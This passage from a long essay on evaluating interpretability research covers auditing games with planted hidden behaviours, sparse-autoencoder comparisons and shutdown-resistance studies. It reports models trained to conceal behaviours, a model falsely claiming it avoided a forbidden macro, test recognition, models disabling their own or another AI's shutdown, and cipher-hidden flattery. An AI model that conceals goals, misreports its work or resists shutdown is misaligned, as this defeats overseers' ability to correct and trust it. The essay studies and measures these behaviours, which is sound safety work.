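People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fix on an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They found interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning.

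Another of their agents uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with each test model. It produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

This game was only partly held out because the researchers had used the same model while developing the investigator. They took steps to avoid overfitting but acknowledge that the results may be unrepresentative.

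### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

One hidden aim is too small a sample for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either examples of successful concealment alone or those examples plus confessions to avoid. The combinations produced $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

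An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and won if any of them was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. Three of the tools are unusual ways of prompting:

- *Prefilling* lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply.
- *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
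- *Text completion* makes the model continue plain text, outside any chat.

The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of these three, in which another model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
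| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three are all black-box tools. Most of their advantage came from the models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those models had learned their behaviour by predicting documents, so it isn't surprising that they revealed it when continuing one. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and on examples of confessions to avoid, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

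The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Their average effect also depended on the training:

| Behaviour planted with | Trained to conceal it with | Average change from a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Successful concealment only | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Concealment and confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
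| Conversations | Successful concealment only | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Concealment and confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so a gain of 6.7 points means solving about one more model. The averages in the four rows roughly cancel out, but honesty steering pulls them down, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 3 points better than ordinary chat. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

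SAEs did help with one model, which argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. However, this was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. All 12 came from the two groups with the weaker concealment training, so the white-box tools showed no average gain on any group that was fully held out.

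### Good evidence that agents failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested some tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

The first is that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version did the work for the agent, which probably explains much of its success.

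Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent questioned the model only about a third as often when it had Petri's transcripts to read.

Finally, the agent could see a relevant clue and still not form the right hypothesis. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing programs that passed the tests without solving the problem.

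These results suggest that the white-box tools may not be the only problem. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might have made more use of the SAE's clue. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But they had already filtered the SAE and oracle outputs in several stages to make them easier to use, so both the white-box and black-box tools had help.

In the online discussion of AuditBench, one commenter was surprised that the paper didn't put more emphasis on the poor white-box results. The researchers had trained the models to resist prompting, but not to resist tools that read their activations, which should have favoured the white-box tools. The commenter had thought a result this bad was less than 10% likely, and saw it as meaningful evidence against auditing models with tools that read high-level concepts from activations. Another commenter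 agreed, but thought it was mainly evidence against current tools and the field's progress so far, since much better white-box methods might still exist. Neither presented the result as a judgement on reverse-engineering, which AuditBench didn't test.

A commenter in another discussion of auditing argued that most of the difficulty is in building good model organisms, because a method's success rate on any one of them will often be close to 0% or 100%. AuditBench's results partly support this. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. If the commenter is right, the number of different behaviours limits how much a benchmark can show, and running the agent more times adds little.

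### Natural language autoencoders

The SAEs in these games produced lists of features that somebody had to interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that produces ordinary English. It trains two copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers take an activation vector $h$ from one layer of the original model.
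2. They feed it to the first copy, the *verbaliser*, in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a short description.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The score is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

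$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two copies weren't relying much on a private code. But the descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and this didn't improve with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over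 several tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. The July 2025 agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents, but not with one trained without them. The first SAE may have been a complicated way to search those documents, so the researchers trained both the NLA and a new SAE on generic text only. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs without seeing any training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

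In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA was not itself trained on the planted documents, but it was initialized as a copy of a model that was. This is fair because an auditor of a real model could build an NLA the same way.

The game was also less held out because the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA trained at a later layer produced descriptions of individual quirks, but none mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would not have known which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. But they checked the new rules against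 reports they had graded by hand and settled them before the final grading.

When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. When they could search all the training data, they tended to look in the wrong part, and an NLA helped. This supports the earlier conclusion that the training data was nearly sufficient if investigators looked in the right place.

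A success rate of 15% also provides little reassurance when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit would find the motive 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 46\%$$

With a 58% success rate, like that of the best tool in AuditBench, it would fall to about 30%.

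### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the reconstruction score.

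Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score rewards closeness to the right activation, which is only loosely connected to truth. They cite an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

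Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. They don't claim that a good reconstruction proves a description true. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this but argue that such checks are least available for production models, where they matter most, because nobody knows those models' true hidden objectives. They propose that auditors separately report claims about what a state does, and mark them as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

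The NLA makes such interventions fairly easy. A researcher edits the description, reconstructs both versions, and steers the model with the difference. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably did more than push the model towards a particular output. However, the model's behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

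Šekrst and Geld accept that this state influences the choice, but they say it might represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about rewards. An auditor needs to know which interpretation is right only if the two predict different behaviour in other situations. Their criticism matters more for the many descriptions that nobody tests. It also fits the CHIVE results, where NLA descriptions rarely stated what caused a behaviour.

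### Whether a non-mechanistic tool counts

An NLA is a white-box tool because it reads a model's internals, but nobody understands how the NLA turns an activation into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser non-mechanistic. They say it can't reveal the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers, and that it might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

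Its success in the audit therefore isn't evidence that reverse-engineering works. It does support the weaker claim that activations can contain useful information that doesn't appear in the model's replies, and ambitious interpretability relies on that claim too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) provides similar evidence. Its question-answering tool did better than all earlier white-box methods on three tasks with models trained to keep a secret, and it matched or exceeded the best black-box method on two of them. That black-box method simply had the model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

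The comparison within the NLA audit is less encouraging for ambitious interpretability. SAEs, which many researchers hoped would supply the parts of a mechanistic explanation, didn't reliably raise the success rate in any version of the game. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the concept of reward-model bias that connected the behaviours. If opaque tools keep performing best in audits, usefulness for auditing will be a weaker reason to pursue reverse-engineering.

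Mechanistic methods could still be valuable for checking the output of opaque tools. An NLA might generate a hundred hypotheses, and an auditor might then use an attribution graph or an intervention to find out which are true. This would be a smaller role than explaining the whole model, but an auditor who can't otherwise tell true descriptions from false ones needs some way to check them.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

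In all these games, researchers plant the behaviour, usually with a small amount of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A natural flaw that developed throughout training might be more diffuse and harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The same kinds of tool gave no benefit on the natural behaviours in CHIVE.

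This objection applies to black-box tools too. Scaffolded text completion did best on models trained on documents, and a natural flaw might not come from documents that describe it. Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and before that training, the ones trained on documents confessed in about half of the tests. A production model with an ordinary bad habit might not have been trained to hide it.

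So the absolute success rates are very weak evidence about real audits. Comparisons between tools are more useful, but only if they hold across several ways of planting a behaviour. The gains from white-box tools in AuditBench did not hold across them.

Another limitation of AuditBench is that every model had a planted behaviour. The agent always submitted ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a model without one. Including some of these models as a null control would measure this. Anthropic did so in a blind test of its own audit process, in which a human auditor and an AI agent had to say which of five models were saboteurs. Two were harmless. The other three misbehaved mainly when Anthropic's own staff used them, and had not been trained to hide it.

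### What internals revealed about production models

In 2026, Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several findings from those audits, including one from the Mythos Preview system card. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and how it behaved in safety tests.

| What the transcript showed | What the NLA added | Independent evidence |
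|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian | It had represented the user as a Russian speaker from early in the message | Researchers found training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers |
| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before using the calculator | An attribution graph agreed |
| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro, then set a variable claiming it hadn't | It was trying to mislead whoever graded the task | None for this case; steering worked in a toy test of similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 |
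| Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and didn't mention a test | It suspected that the scenario was constructed | Related measurements changed as expected |

The first finding is the most convincing, because the NLA led researchers to a fault in the training data that anyone with access could check. But even there, researchers may not have needed to read activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that in four cases, including the language-switching and calculator ones, older Claude models could often guess the published cause from a description of the behaviour. The Mythos Preview case has the least support. The transcript already showed the false variable, and the NLA added a motive, which is the kind of claim that Šekrst and Geld want auditors to treat as a hypothesis.

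The finding about tests has the most data behind it. Anthropic reports signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude's chat service. It rose when researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

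These percentages are hard to interpret individually. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any token's description mentioned a test. If tokens were independent, a rate of only 0.6% per token would flag 26% of transcripts. Some of the flagged descriptions only named the benchmark, and recognising a familiar type of problem isn't quite the same as believing that someone is watching. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same manipulations.

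The measure can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it outright, partly because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

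## Doing better than prompting, probes and other simple methods

In AuditBench, tools that read a model's activations mostly did worse than tools that only prompted it. Marks had already argued that researchers should compare interpretability with simpler methods more often, on tasks that people would want to solve even if interpretability didn't exist, such as making a model more honest. Finding the circuit for a behaviour doesn't qualify, because only interpretability could do it.

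He argues that if an insight lets researchers solve a problem that nobody else can solve, it is probably neither illusory nor unimportant. An illusory insight should fail as soon as someone tries to use it, and an insight that solves a problem evidently matters for something. The test also works for new kinds of claim, because a practical task doesn't require anyone to guess in advance how the claim might be wrong. Researchers mostly invented controls such as random networks after a type of finding had misled them, so new types of claim usually lack a suitable control at first.

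Stephen Casper raised this idea before Marks's talk, saying on the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineering applications would help show whether the field was making progress. He thought most interpretability research in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted a more even mix of that and engineering work.

Marks distinguishes three grades of comparison:

- In a *fair fight*, the rival methods get the same data and the same access to the model as the interpretability method.
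- With *no holds barred*, the rivals can use anything, including new data collected for the purpose.
- *In the wild*, the problem is also one that has come up in practice and that somebody needs to solve.

Suppose a method makes a model more honest by using its activations and some examples of honest answers. In a fair fight, it has to beat telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on them (training it a little further). Marks asks only for a fair fight, even on a toy task, because he thinks winning one already provides most of the validation. The higher grades also depend on which problems will occur naturally, and he thinks people can partly settle that by argument. But he wants the method to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of. Nobody can be sure that a method meets this condition, and his own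 example turned out not to.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted concept from a classifier. They trained a probe to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then tested it on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. A probe that relied entirely on gender would get about half of these right, and this probe got 63%.

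SHIFT finds the SAE features that most affect the probe's answers. A person looks at each feature and ablates the ones they judge irrelevant to the profession. Researchers can then train the probe a little further. This raised its accuracy to 93%, as good as a probe trained on unbiased data, although the researchers never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The only competing method Marks could think of under those rules was a concept bottleneck, a classifier that has to decide using concepts people have named.

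*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and then train an ordinary probe on what is left. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test set, both overall and for the group the probe did worst on.

| Method | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, 55 features ablated, no further training | 88.5% | 76% |
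| Only the 10 features right after the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The result for word deletion depends somewhat on the layer. On layer 4, the layer used for SHIFT, it scored 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT without further training. But a fair comparison allows the baseline to use another layer.

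The ten features in the second row come from a point where the model has converted each token into numbers but has not yet combined it with any other token, so they can represent little more than which words are present. Ablating them produced most of SHIFT's effect. In another model, a probe that used only the average embedding of the remaining words scored 92.7%, so a language model is barely necessary for this task.

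The post's criticism is of the dataset, not SHIFT. Marks agreed with it and distinguished two findings that the original experiment could have supported. The experiment still shows that SHIFT works as intended, but not that it can do something other methods can't. The first finding wasn't guaranteed, since the ablations might have left enough information about gender for the probe to keep using it.

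Marks is not confident that SHIFT would succeed on a harder task where word deletion fails, because SHIFT may have worked here only by doing the equivalent of deleting words. The third row of the table is some evidence that it did more than that, since ablating features from later in the model also improved the probe a great deal overall. But this left the worst group at 58.5%, and Marks calls the evidence that SHIFT would work more generally very weak. One advantage of SHIFT is that it can expose a misleading correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem.

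### Sparse autoencoders against cheaper rivals

Three sets of results in early 2025 compared SAEs with simple methods more broadly. *AxBench* (2025), published in January, tests whether a method can detect a given concept in text and whether it can steer a model towards that concept. A language model writes the examples by answering an instruction normally and then again with the concept worked in, even if the result isn't fully coherent. Simple baselines did better than SAEs on these tests, and the best way to steer a model towards a concept was to ask for it in the prompt.

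In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They chose conditions that should have favoured SAEs: little training data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. An ordinary probe has to fit a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector. If an SAE has a feature for the concept, an SAE probe only has to find that feature, which should take fewer examples and be less sensitive to wrong labels.

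SAE probes beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but two equally good methods would each win about half the time, so a few wins are weak evidence that SAE probes are better. It is more informative to test whether researchers get better results when they can choose between both kinds of probe than when they have only ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from having the choice. Some datasets were also more useful than others for comparing methods. On one, every score in the comparison was at least 0.99, so no method could do much better than the rest, while on another the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.86.

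Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March. It had predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, because an interpretable classifier should be more robust. But ordinary probes were much better at detecting harmful intent. SAEs also did poorly at *unlearning* (removing particular knowledge from a model).

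Nanda said he would have been content if the SAE probes had been only slightly worse. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were bad. He also said this experiment was only one reason the team cut back its work on SAEs. Other reasons were that SAEs miss some features, that features often fail to activate when they should, and that most of the successes on practical tasks seemed niche or contrived.

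Marks objected that the probing experiment didn't really test SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalise better. That depends on whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is a separate hypothesis. He would accept a test in which a person uses their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use, as in SHIFT.

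But his reasoning makes the result worse for interpretability in general. In his view, a probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, because people can use it without understanding anything. So when such a probe does better than SAEs, it shows that the task needed less interpretability than people had thought, and not just that SAEs are the wrong kind.

Later work has partly reversed the steering result. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features, SAEs come close on AxBench to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The selected features also had the effects their labels implied, even when the researchers used only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure. This suggests that the dictionary already contained many of the directions needed for steering,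 and that the earlier results were poor partly because researchers had chosen or labelled features badly.

This supports SAEs as a description of the model more than as a practical tool. A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can also use them to find a direction for it without an SAE. And because prompting did better than fine-tuning in AxBench, a method that nearly matches LoRA still needs to outperform prompting.

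The results on detecting and locating known concepts have held up better. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and no better than a direction from one pair of prompts in the Sonnet 4.5 case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions a counterexample in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, but they did worse on English-only data.

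### Concepts that nobody specified

All of these comparisons start with a concept that somebody has already named. A probe needs examples of its concept, so it can't discover one that nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE learns its whole dictionary without labeled examples.

The DeepMind team's favourite example came from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They found some features that were active when a text mentioned a person or thing the model knew facts about, and others that were active for names it didn't recognise. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. There are many uninteresting ways to stop a model from saying "I don't know", but this one impressed the team because the search that found the features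 had nothing to do with refusing to answer.

SAEs also need a baseline when they are used for discovery, but it should be another way of generating hypotheses, such as a clustering algorithm or a person reading many of the model's responses, rather than a probe. A participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results said that SAEs, like clustering, are good for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divide it up strangely or leave things out. Once somebody has a hypothesis, he said, a supervised method will probably test it better. He thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's internals and no expensive training beforehand. The DeepMind team is more positive, but neither view is based on a direct comparison like the ones for steering and probing.

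Another white-box method has done much better than prompting at a task of this kind, finding out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. Researchers compared the model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the difference. The model then wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good as agents limited to simple prompts at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

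A ratio as large as the second figure usually means that the baseline was close to zero. If prompting identified 2% of the details, a thirtyfold improvement would bring that to 60%, but if it identified 0.1%, the same improvement would bring it to only 3%. In both cases, looking inside the model clearly worked better than prompting. But the result doesn't show progress in reverse-engineering, because the method is a subtraction and doesn't explain how the model computes anything.

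### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

In other cases, researchers have answered a question about a model without looking inside it. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. In its tests, models working through maths problems on a computer learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some disabled the shutdown script, even after being told in advance to allow it to run. One possible explanation was that the models wanted to survive.

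Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the maths task or at least save its progress. They therefore suspected that two of its instructions conflicted and that it was unclear which took priority. To test this, they changed the prompt and ran each version 1,000 times.

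| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but also told it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% overstates the model's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt to save its work. The fourth version is the most informative, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when it faced being wiped, but this one didn't resist at all. The same clear instructions also stopped all resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

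A run of perfect results can't prove that the rate of resistance is zero. If Gemini resisted 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

so the experiment rules out rates much above that, and only for this set-up. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear in a modified version. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording.

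A commenter objected that the researchers had explained away the interesting part. AI safety researchers have long worried that a capable system will avoid being shut down whatever its goal is, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. The commenter argued that a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing exactly this, and that an instruction that prevents it on one occasion doesn't show that the underlying reasoning has gone. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version, in which the model protects the task it has just been given, and provide no evidence that training produced a general drive to survive. The commenter didn't think these were different in kind. The experiment established what caused the behaviour in this environment, but not how worried people should be about it.

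Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found the risk of models committing sabotage to preserve themselves fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of their goals. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, whose prompts contained no such language, found that the newer Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of good interactions. Protecting another model is a different behaviour, so this doesn't overturn the finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it does mean that conflicting instructions about a task may not explain every case.

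The DeepMind team didn't need white-box methods in the Gemini case. It didn't try any, and they would have taken a lot of resources, so the case doesn't show that they would have failed. The team says it no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. Here, the rigour came from changing the prompt to test what the model's reasoning suggested, instead of simply believing it.

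### Tasks where internals should help

Defenders of interpretability can reply, as Marks himself has, that many of these contests were poorly chosen. Ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing any problem people can see in a model's outputs, because they can collect examples and train on them. So Marks doesn't expect interpretability to outperform it at steering a model with demonstrations, building an accurate classifier from representative data, or making a model resist attempts to bypass its safety training.

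He thinks it is more promising where the usual approach isn't possible. Suppose all the X-rays of patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data might require moving sick patients between hospitals, but a method like SHIFT might remove the classifier's sensitivity to the hospital without new X-rays. In a more worrying case, a model behaves well in every situation its developers can construct because it is waiting for a real opportunity to do harm. No data they can collect would distinguish it from a model that is actually well behaved.

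One of the commenters doubted that such problems would arise much in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Marks accepts that outside research, people should often try to get better data first. At least one result is encouraging, though. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Helena Casademunt, Marks and others removed directions for undesired concepts from the activations during such training. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it was up to ten times less misaligned than a model trained normally. They did not change the training data, because the rules of the task prohibited it, so the result is a fair comparison with methods under the same restriction but not a test against every available method.

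This reply works well for AxBench, where anyone can ask for the concept in the prompt, but less well for the probing results. Kantamneni and colleagues chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage, and the DeepMind team predicted that SAEs would win, then found that they didn't. If researchers call a task unsuitable only after SAEs lose on it, no result can count against SAEs.

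### Methods that might improve

A new method that does worse than simpler ones today can also overtake them later. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes ambitious work as a slow bet that real understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging individual claims instead of dismissing whole areas of research, partly because dismissing a topic that turns out to matter does damage.

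Marks uses information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon developed at Bell Labs, to discuss whether a theory's elegance is a good reason to expect it to be widely useful. Marks thinks elegance is weak evidence when a theory has had a reasonable amount of time and still has no applications, since plenty of elegant mathematics has none. Elegance becomes a much better reason to expect more applications once the theory has solved a few problems that other methods couldn't. On this view, ambitious interpretability needs some first successes, however small, but it doesn't need to be useful everywhere yet.

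Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that a gap can shrink, in this case within about sixteen months. But when a developer releases a more capable model, baselines such as prompting it and reading its reasoning often become more effective with no extra research, while an SAE has to be retrained for the new model. The most informative evidence would therefore be a series of comparisons on the same task over several years, each using up-to-date baselines.

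### Where a model's words mislead

Simple methods may also fail in the cases where failure would be most dangerous. Reading Gemini's reasoning was useful because it pointed to the real cause. Marks gives an invented example in which this would not work. A user tells a chatbot an old joke about atoms, and the chatbot praises it. The chatbot's reasoning is written in a simple cipher, and decoding it shows that the chatbot thought the joke was stale and decided to flatter the user. A person who couldn't read the cipher would see nothing wrong with the conversation. Future models might reason in a form that nobody can decode, or write reasoning that looks innocent.

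Rewording the prompt could fail too, if a model behaves well because it recognises the new version as a test. Subtracting a direction was valuable for Sonnet 4.5 because the ordinary tests had become unreliable for this reason.

This is a good argument for having methods that don't depend on what a model says, but there is not yet much reason to trust the existing ones in these conditions. In Pando, only the gradient-based methods helped reliably when models gave false explanations, and no tool helped much on the AuditBench models with the strongest training against confessing. Even where the baseline is weak, researchers still have to show that their interpretability method does better.

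To show that they can do better than simple methods, interpretability researchers need tasks on which those methods demonstrably fail. Marks says that in all the work he knows of on classifying statements as true or false, asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. He wants tests of lie detection in which asking doesn't work. The post on SHIFT similarly proposes using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, or to stop a reward model from favouring flattery over correct answers. It notes that researchers have mostly practised on much easier pairs of concepts, such as gender and profession.

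Harder tests can be difficult to score. If a method makes a model confess to a secret that nobody can check, researchers can't tell whether the confession is true. They would have to plant the secret themselves, and planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones.

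## Standards fixed in advance: scorecards, targets and dated forecasts

People who can choose a test after seeing the results can usually find one that supports what they already thought. Suppose there are nine tests of a method, and a good method passes each one 80% of the time while a worthless one passes 20% of the time. If a researcher names one test beforehand and the method passes it, the odds that the method is good rise by a factor of four ($0.8/0.2$). But if she runs all nine and then announces whichever result she likes best, a pass means very little, because the chance that a worthless method passes at least one is

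$$1 - 0.8^9 \approx 87\%$$

A sceptic can do the same thing in reverse. A good method will fail at least one of the nine tests 87% of the time, so a critic who chooses a test after seeing the results can usually cite a failure. Real tests overlap, which makes these figures less extreme, but both sides still have this problem. The Google DeepMind team's probing result did so much damage to the case for SAEs because the team had predicted the opposite, rather than looking for a failure afterwards.

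Sometimes a better test comes along later, as random-network controls did. Its results should count, but researchers should still report how the method did on the test they named in advance.

### Bars that moved

Nanda is a proponent whose standard for success has changed. The summary of his 2025 interview with Wiblin describes a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The field has fallen far short of the older standard, full reverse-engineering, but the Sonnet 4.5 steering result can count as a success by the newer one. Nanda announced the change and gave his reasons, so he misled nobody, but successes by the new standard are not evidence that the field is close to meeting the old one.

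Stephen Casper, a sceptic, set a standard in advance on a much smaller scale. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, with a probability for each. He scored them in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024* on 21 May, the day the paper came out. The full list also appears in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money.

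| | What the paper would do | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Met |
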